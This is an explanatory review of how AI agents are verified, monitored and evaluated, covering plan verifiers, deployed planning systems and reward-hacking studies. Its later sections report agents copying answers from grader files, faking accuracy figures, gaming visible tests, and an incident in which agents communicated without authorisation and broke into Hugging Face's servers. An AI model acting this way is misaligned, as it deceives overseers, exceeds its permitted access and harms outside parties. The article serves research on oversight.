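$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\;\; \exists c' \in \text{NoFlown}:\;\; c' \prec c \;\wedge\; c'.\text{id} = c.\text{id} \;\wedge\; c'.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

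Every cancellation c must follow a check c′ that confirmed nobody had flown on the same reservation. The symbol ≺ means "happens before".

When a customer makes a request, the language model writes a plan as a diagram of steps and branches. A verification program then tries to prove that every tool call will receive valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every route through it obeys the formulas. Suppose a plan looks up the booking, checks that it is less than 24 hours old and cancels it. The verifier rejects this plan because it doesn't check for flown flights, and the model gets up to eight attempts to repair it. If none passes every check, the agent uses the best partly verified plan.

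The agent may still depart from the plan during execution, so a monitor checks each tool call against the formulas and blocks any that would break one. The plan then shows the agent which steps remain open. The plan can also cover later duties, such as reading a file back after writing it, which a check on a single action can't enforce in advance.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks, which involved airline bookings, retail orders and work with files and documents. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four:

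| Tasks | Completed, no guard | Completed without violations, no guard | Completed without violations, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

No run with Soteria had a violation, but the scoring again used the same formulas that the monitor enforces. He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the formulas may fit these tasks better than they would fit new tasks.

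On file and document tasks, whether Soteria helped depends on how much the rules matter. Without Soteria, the agent completed 13 tasks but broke a rule in eight of them. It completed only eight tasks with Soteria. Soteria did better if those rules protect something important, but if a completed document is just as useful when the agent never read it back, the agent simply completed five fewer tasks because of the guard.

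He and colleagues credit the verified plans for much of the improvement, but in their breakdown of results on the airline tasks, the monitor accounts for more of it. With Gemini 3 Flash, an unverified plan led to success without violations in 32% of tasks. Verification left this at 32%, adding ready-made sub-plans for common procedures raised it to 38%, and adding the monitor raised it to 62%. With GPT-5.4-mini, the four figures were 44%, 46%, 50% and 60%. The breakdown doesn't include the same monitor without a plan, so it can't show how much of the monitor's gain depended on having a plan to fall back on.

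Hong and colleagues tested checks without plans on a similar set of airline tasks, which allows a rough comparison. GPT-5's task completion rose by only 2 points with their checks, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose by 24 points with Soteria. This suggests that plans help, though the models and exact tasks differed. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a guard, because Soteria writes a new plan after each message from the customer. On file tasks, which need only one plan, Soteria was cheaper than the unguarded agent.

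### When blocking an action doesn't save the task

Other evidence is much less encouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for language-model agents. In one of them, which also used τ-bench, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". When the guard blocked an action, the agents found another unsafe route.

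A guard that blocks most unsafe attempts can still allow many unsafe outcomes if the agent keeps trying. If each new route has an independent 6% chance of getting past the guard, an agent that tries 20 routes has a 71% chance of finding one that works. Hong and colleagues' checks avoid this problem for the rules they cover, because the tool rejects a forbidden call however often the agent repeats it. Their agents could still cause harm that no rule covered, and the experiment would not have counted it.

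The quality of the rules therefore matters at least as much as their enforcement. On one benchmark in the review, only 25% to 34% of the PDDL that language models wrote from English descriptions had the right meaning. Soteria depends on people to find such errors because its verifier, like VAL, checks plans only against the rules as written. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of their nine main claims, including the verifier tax, because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow area.

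## Records of planning agents in real use

In the comparisons so far, researchers chose the tasks. A deployed agent has to handle whatever comes up, but people or other software usually stand ready to overrule it, so its record is partly theirs. Seven systems have a public record detailed enough to examine:

| System | What chooses the actions | Learned part | What stands behind it | Who reports the results |
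|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent, spacecraft (1999) | Symbolic planner and a program that carries out its plans | None | A single command switches it off | Developers and other NASA researchers |
| Simple Planner, Mars rover (since 2023) | Onboard scheduler | None described | Fault protection, staff on Earth | Developers |
| Loon balloons (2019–2020) | Learned policy | The whole policy | Safety software, human operators | Developers |
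| Tokamak in Lausanne (2022) | Learned policy | The whole policy | Conventional controller at the start, machine protection | Developers |
| Google data-centre cooling (since 2018) | Search using learned predictions | The predictions | Local control system, human operators | Developers |
| X-62A aircraft (2022–2023) | Learned policies | The policies | Safety pilots, flight limits | US military |
| Waymo robotaxis | Only partly disclosed | Only partly disclosed | Remote staff, limits on where and when the cars drive | The company, regulators, insurance researchers |

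### A symbolic planner in deep space

NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1 in 1998 to test new technology. Controllers normally send a spacecraft a detailed, timed list of commands. In May 1999 they instead gave Deep Space 1 goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation, and let a program called Remote Agent work out the commands. Its planner made a schedule from explicit rules about the spacecraft. An executive program carried it out, and a diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware to detect faults. Engineers wrote the rules and models, so the system involved no learning.

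*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999), written by the agent's developers, reports that Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on Monday 17 May. It handled a simulated camera fault by making a new plan. Early on Tuesday, however, it failed to turn off the ion engine on schedule because its executive component had stopped carrying out the plan. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and controllers ended the run after the agent had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives.

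The cause was a timing fault between two tasks in the executive that woke each other with signals. One task would check for a new signal and, if there was none, sleep until the next one. In flight, a signal arrived in the brief gap between the check and the sleep. The task missed the signal and went to sleep, the other task waited for a reply, and neither could continue. The programmers should have put the check and the sleep in a critical section, which stops anything else from happening between them.

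The fault never appeared in more than 300 hours of system tests. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, the team ran the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. Whether a signal falls into the gap depends on timing details that testers don't control and that can differ between a ground computer and a spacecraft.

A model checker is a program that explores every possible order of events in a simplified model of the code, so it doesn't depend on such luck. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* reports that Havelund, Lowry and colleagues used one on part of the executive in 1997. They found five errors, one with exactly the pattern that later halted the agent. But they were evaluating the technique, and had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole executive. The programmers wrote the faulty code after this check had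 ended, in a different part of the program.

After the halt, Havelund and colleagues asked for the source code and tried to find the fault over a weekend, without being told where it was. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines, another wrote a small model of them, and by Sunday the model checker had found the deadlock. It helped that they knew the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and that they recognised the pattern from 1997. The experiment is still a good reason to check code again after it changes, because a proof or check covers only the version examined, and the earlier one was two years out of date.

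The team had a repair ready within a day, but mission managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because they considered it insufficiently tested and the fault very unlikely to recur. On Friday, the agent flew a new six-hour scenario with the faulty code still in place and met the remaining objectives. During this run, some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, and the agent correctly halted the engine's startup. "All objectives met" therefore means only that each capability worked at least once in about 35 hours of flight, so it doesn't measure reliability.

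The developers measured one error rate, for the planner. Their tests had assumed that the spacecraft needed at most 20 minutes to turn, but real turns could take over an hour. They had also compressed a six-day scenario into two days, which removed the slack between activities. Under these conditions, the planner's search sometimes ran out of time. After redesigning the scenario, Nayak and colleagues found that the planner would still fail to produce a plan at about 0.5% of possible start times, and they prepared a procedure for that case. Tests using automatically generated combinations of settings had missed the problem, and they found it by working out when the structure of the plan would change and testing around those times.

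### Planning on Mars

NASA's rover Perseverance has used an onboard scheduler called Simple Planner since October 2023. According to JPL (2024), the laboratory that operates the rover, staff on Earth find it hard to predict how long an activity will take or how cold the rover will get, so they used to allow generous margins, which left the rover idle with energy to spare. The scheduler tracks the battery, heating and data volume, and adjusts the day's activities when one fails or ends early. It also decides when the rover sleeps, but staff on Earth still choose the activities.

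According to JPL (2025), development began in 2016 and the test campaign in October 2021, so the planner was tested for two years before its first use. Operators then adopted it in stages, as Waldram (2025) describes in *Rollout of the Simple Planner*. Several years of routine use is much better evidence than 35 hours, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because an operator can keep using a scheduler that makes mistakes if those mistakes only waste time.

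In December 2025, Perseverance also made two drives along routes that a language model helped plan. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes how Anthropic's Claude models, working on Earth, used images of the terrain to choose waypoints, the places where the rover starts following new instructions. Engineers checked the commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them. Two drives can show that the method is feasible, but not whether it is more reliable than human route planners.

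### Learned policies in physical control

Loon, a company owned by Alphabet, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. The balloons had no propellers, so they stayed near one place by rising or sinking into winds that blew the right way. In 2020, Marc Bellemare and colleagues described in *Nature* a policy, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, that chose whether a balloon should go up, go down or stay level. In a 39-day test over the Pacific, balloons using this policy spent 79% of the time within 50 kilometres of their target, compared with 72% for those using Loon's earlier hand-written controller.

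This is one of the better field comparisons of a learned policy with explicit rules, because both controllers flew balloons over the same ocean in the same weeks. But drifting out of range does no harm in itself, so the test provides little evidence about dangerous errors. A simulator that Google later released for this task has separate safety layers to keep altitude, balloon pressure and the battery within limits. With these layers in place, a policy can be good at finding winds without being able to keep the balloon within those limits itself. Loon closed in 2021, which ended the chance of a longer record.

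In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues reported using a learned policy to control plasma in a research tokamak in Lausanne. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber that confines hot plasma with magnets. The policy took over after a conventional controller had created the plasma, and it set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes, and in one experiment it kept two separate plasmas in the chamber for about a fifth of a second.

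The policy makes 10,000 decisions per second, but errors don't necessarily compound, because it receives new measurements at each step and can correct a small error before it matters. Experiments on this machine last only seconds, so they can't reveal slow problems, such as a sensor that drifts over several months in a power station.

Data centres provide longer records. In 2018 Google and DeepMind gave a learned system direct control of the cooling in several of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, it predicted how different settings would affect energy use and picked the best settings that met safety constraints. A local control system then rechecked the instructions, much as a shield would, and operators could take over at any time. The companies reported that energy savings grew from about 12% to about 30% over nine months. In 2022 Jerry Luo and colleagues reported savings of about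 9% and 13% from a reinforcement-learning controller in two other commercial buildings.

These savings measure the combined performance of the controller and its checks, so they do not show how often the local system rejected an instruction.

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified so that experimental software can fly it. In December 2022, agents trained with machine learning flew it for more than 17 hours. DARPA, the US defence research agency, reported 21 test flights between then and September 2023, during which the teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In the last of these tests, the agents fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other.

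Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the agent off. DARPA reported that they never had to do so during the dogfights. However, the system also automatically disconnects experimental software if the aircraft leaves a permitted range of flight, so the agents could have made errors without a pilot having to intervene. The military didn't publish who won. The teams kept changing the software, so the 21 flights didn't all test the same agent.

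### Robotaxis and their human baseline

Waymo, another Alphabet company, has by far the largest record of operating driverless cars, but that record is also the hardest to connect to a particular method. In 2022 Waymo researchers published a driving policy that combined imitation of human drivers with reinforcement learning, but publication doesn't show that the cars on the road use it. The crash data reflect the whole car and the commercial service around it, so the results can't be attributed specifically to reinforcement learning or to explicit rules.

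By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Its methods have passed peer review, most recently for a comparison over 56.7 million miles. The newer figures apply the same methods to more driving.

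One dispute concerns crashes that human drivers never report. Operators of driverless cars must report even minor contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, while an estimated 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo adjusts the injury benchmark for this underreporting. If it does so by dividing the police figure by 0.68, the unadjusted benchmark is about 2.56. Waymo's rate is still 74% lower than that, so the adjustment alone can't account for the result.

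The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. A 95% reduction and "55 fewer" crashes imply about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still a large improvement over the benchmark.

Critics can also object that the benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on current traffic, and that nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers. Better data exist on the age of the cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study in which insurers from Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than the latest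 models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the gap.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, provides a more independent estimate. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). This is consistent with the higher figures because it includes milder crashes, and Waymo's advantage seems to grow with severity.

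Jang identifies a less obvious problem. About half of all driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers, and an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Jang compared the more severe crashes of driverless and human-driven cars from 2021 to 2024:

| Cars | Share of crashes with an injury |
|---|---|
| Driverless, empty | 14% |
| Driverless, with passengers | 44% |
| Human-driven | 66% |

Empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in injuries between crashes of driverless and human-driven cars. That part of the difference is a real benefit, since fewer people get hurt, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo's total also includes the miles driven empty, so a comparison per passenger-mile would look less favourable. However, the number of crashes in which an airbag opens should depend less on whether the car is carrying passengers, and Waymo's reduction in those crashes is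 also 82%.

Jang also found that operators' written descriptions of crashes often omit facts recorded elsewhere in the same report. Among crashes whose reports named a police agency, a language model given only the description judged 46% not reportable, because the description never mentioned the police. Researchers who rely on these descriptions may underestimate how serious the crashes were.

The kinds of crashes differ as well. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169. In most of the front-to-rear crashes, the other driver probably hit the robotaxi. Jang found that in rear-end crashes above a certain severity, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Human drivers strike and are struck equally often in such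 crashes. Abrupt braking by the driverless cars could cause this pattern, but Jang found no sign of it in how the cars were moving at impact.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. SFist reports in *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) that the water swept the car into a creek. Other cars stalled on flooded streets in Austin.

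The car detected the danger but responded to it wrongly, whereas the driving system that classified pedestrians as red lights failed at perception. The recall report gives no cause. SFist suggests that Waymo may have overcorrected after earlier cars stopped in traffic because of small puddles, which would mean that the company replaced a frequent but harmless error with a rare but dangerous one.

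Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an immediate remedy, used weather controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. These restrictions limit where the agent drives but don't change how it responds to a flooded road. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the first restrictions weren't enough.

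In May, Waymo stopped freeway rides in several cities because its cars had driven into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. It later made corrections and resumed the rides. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard", and the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere. A new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo is still working on a permanent fix.

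None of the 11 closed-lane incidents involved a collision, so they don't appear in the crash rates. The published comparison covers surface streets, where Waymo's record may be as good as it looks. But freeway repair crews need to know how often cars enter closed lanes, and the crash rate can stay at zero while this keeps happening, until a worker is in the way. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* mentions a CNN count of hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres, which Waymo called largely isolated incidents. Neither description can be converted into a rate without the number of trips in which each situation arose.

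Without mileage, crash counts can make a growing fleet seem less safe than it is. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year because there were more cars, while the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

### How much a record without failures can show

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no failures is the upper end of what the record allows at 95% confidence:

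$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, if an event hasn't occurred in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. If all 21 flights of the X-62A had been free of serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% per flight. A fleet that had driven 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash could still have a true rate of 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even that record couldn't establish that the fleet was less deadly than ordinary traffic. Quartz (2026) notes the same difficulty with Waymo's data, and that Waymo's cars drive only on roads mapped in advance.

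The rule also requires later use to resemble the trials. Based on Remote Agent's 3,000 runs on Earth, the estimated chance of the timing fault was at most about 0.1% per run, yet it occurred on the first run in space. The timing on the spacecraft probably made the fault more likely, though the team may just have been very unlucky.

Failures are probably not independent either, especially in a fleet. Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, but according to NHTSA's flood report, 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. One storm can therefore test the same weakness in every car in a city. A safeguard can also fail for many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars reached dark traffic lights at the same time and sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do. SFist reports that the requests overwhelmed the staff, and cars stalled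 in traffic. Millions of ordinary miles give almost no information about such an event, because in normal driving these requests arrive a few at a time.

A safeguard that works can hide how often the agent needs it. Suppose the warehouse robot makes a dangerous error on one trip in 1,000 and a supervisor catches 99 errors in 100. One trip in 100,000 then ends in an accident, and there is a 61% chance of no accident at all in 50,000 trips. A manager who dismissed the supervisor because there had been no accidents should expect about 50 in the next 50,000 trips. To estimate the robot's own error rate, the manager would need a log of every time the supervisor stepped in.

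Selective publication can also bias these records. If ten teams each test an agent 20 times, and every agent fails in 5% of trials, three or four teams will probably see no failures. If only those teams publish, readers will see several perfect records and no sign of the 5% failure rate. Mandatory crash reports reduce this problem for robotaxis. The results for the balloons, the tokamak and the cooling systems did not come from mandatory reporting. The developers decided what to measure and when to publish.

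## Incident reports on language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning

A language-model agent with a command line can run almost any program, so it can behave unexpectedly in many more ways than Loon's balloons, which could only go up, go down or stay level. AI companies now use reinforcement learning to train such agents on long tasks, such as writing software, and another program scores the results. That score can differ from what the designer wanted, as it did for the boat in CoastRunners, so researchers have looked for reward hacking in these agents too.

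### Two models with the same base

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks that an agent could solve honestly or by a shortcut. Each task involved building data pipelines, searching server logs, speeding up programs or reconstructing records from several files. The agents had a command line, Python and 15 minutes per task. A program then searched the log of each agent's commands for six kinds of exploit.

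In one task, the agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 finished in two steps by finding a file belonging to the grader and copying the answers from it. In another task, the agent had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the code that checked submissions, worked out that the code never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

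DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 from the same base model, using reinforcement learning alone for R1-Zero and mainly example answers for V3. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of attempts and R1-Zero in 13.9%. With about 275 scored attempts per model, that is roughly 2 exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero, a gap far too large to be chance. The breakdown by area is less trustworthy because it shows V3 using exploits in all four areas, which is impossible with only two exploits.

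Thaman acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning than V3 but also lacked the example answers, which may have taught V3 to do tasks in the expected way. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the result suggestive evidence from one model family.

OpenAI's models show the same pattern, with exploit rates of 0.9% for GPT-4o, 6.8% for o1 and 11.8% for o3. The last two are reasoning models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 3.9%, and its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no exploits. Thaman attributes this difference to a stronger emphasis on reasoning in the older model, but the newer one may simply be better behaved. Sonnet 4.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning, so such training doesn't always lead to frequent reward hacking.

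Exploits became more common in every model when the honest solution took more work:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Both versions had the same shortcuts, but a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls in the harder version and 12 in the easier one. The increase for Sonnet 4.5 alone could be due to chance.

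### Longer programs and planted shortcuts

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, a visible test might check sorting or grouping, and a hidden test might require both in a single query. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

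Nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap was at most 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines but reached 100 points for some programs over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Letting the agents work longer didn't reliably close the gap.

Some of the gap between visible and hidden test scores clearly came from gaming. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the expected outputs of the visible tests. But ordinary programming mistakes also produce a gap. If each feature works 95% of the time, and a visible test needs one feature while a hidden test needs three, a program written without gaming passes 95% of the visible tests and about 86% of the hidden ones. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the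 gap came from poor programming. The experiment didn't compare the same model with and without reinforcement learning.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoided this ambiguity by planting the shortcuts themselves. They added a simulated file system to text versions of games such as Wordle and Battleship. The file system contained hidden solutions, game code with a bug, or files for reading and changing an opponent's instructions. Software recorded every use of a shortcut. Each run was three games in a row. The 12 models used a shortcut in 17.2% of runs on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

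This measure also has a weakness, because it counts merely opening a hidden file as a hack. But as in Thaman's results, most models used shortcuts more often as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. In longer runs of Wordle, after a model first used a shortcut, it almost always did so again.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve secret text, called a flag. The agents had no permission to use the internet or contact one another. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

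METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched found a way to communicate through a shared software service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its servers and some private data. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

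Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags, but they had read that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. METR concludes that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasizes the agents' search for solutions online more, but also describes their efforts to satisfy the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the extra check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

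Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, explaining, "However task impossible, peers doing it." A few agents refused to take part, but METR found none that tried to alert a human. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, six days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and used the time to strengthen and test its security. When it published its account on 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

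### What the incident says about training

The behaviour fits specification gaming, and OpenAI compares it to the CoastRunners boat. It also partly resembles the behaviour Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe, in which an agent runs experiments to learn where its reward comes from. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to find out more about the scorer, but they did so to help other agents, which is hard to explain if each was only maximising its own score.

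The best evidence that reinforcement learning contributed to the incident comes from OpenAI's training records. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and training rewarded the result. OpenAI found that this kind of probing and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. However, there was no comparison run that trained the same model without those rewards.

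METR couldn't establish how the behaviour arose in training, because the question was outside the scope agreed with OpenAI and METR had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the material. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called this unacceptable if the models really were conspiring. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out deception by its analysis agents.

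Other causes mattered too. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the discussion.

Instructions and surrounding software also made a large difference. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by more than a factor of 100 when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Even that may not be enough at this scale. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise attempt a break-in, a hundredfold reduction still leaves 10, and a single agent can share what it finds with all the others.

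Containment also failed. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using an unauthorised message board and the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Such monitoring can miss some exploits, though. In Thaman's tests, models with visible reasoning gave no explicit justification for 28% of their exploits.

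Most of the 700 agents also joined an attack that others had started, so for estimating how often this happens, the incident is closer to a single event than to 700 independent failures. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all major AI companies, but those reports still don't give a rate.

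### Fewer opportunities for harm

An agent's incident record depends on its opportunities to cause harm as well as its tendency to do so. Balloon and tokamak controllers have not broken into another company's servers, but they had no means of doing so. Suppose two agents each take a harmful shortcut in 1% of the cases where one is available. If the first agent never encounters a shortcut and the second encounters one in a tenth of its tasks, then in 10,000 tasks the first causes no incidents and the second about ten.

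Small learned agents exploit the loopholes available to them. With a command line, the CoastRunners agent might have changed the score directly. The cleaner record of most learned planners may therefore reflect their fixed, narrow set of actions more than their training.

Thaman tested how opportunity affects exploitation by restricting file access, protecting the grading code and checking each step. These changes to the environment reduced the overall exploit rate of the same models from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

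A narrow set of actions is a safety advantage, even if we can infer little from it about the agent's tendencies. A robotaxi can kill someone using only its steering and brakes, but its designers know in advance which actions to check. Nobody can list all the harmful actions available to an agent that can write and run its own programs.

Some evidence also suggests that newer language models behave better. Rabanser and colleagues found that rule violations in simulated airline service were much rarer in the newest models. Roth and colleagues' results are more mixed. OpenAI's o3 used shortcuts in 16.0% of runs, the later GPT-5-Codex in 23.3%, and the still newer GPT-5.4 in 8.5%.

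The customer-service results, which show fewer violations, are compatible with the Hugging Face incident because the agents worked under different conditions. An airline agent has a few tools and mostly handles requests it can fulfil, whereas the ExploitGym agents had command lines, very large reasoning budgets and many tasks that may have been impossible. An airline can therefore learn more from the customer-service results than a company that runs a command-line agent overnight on an unsolved problem.
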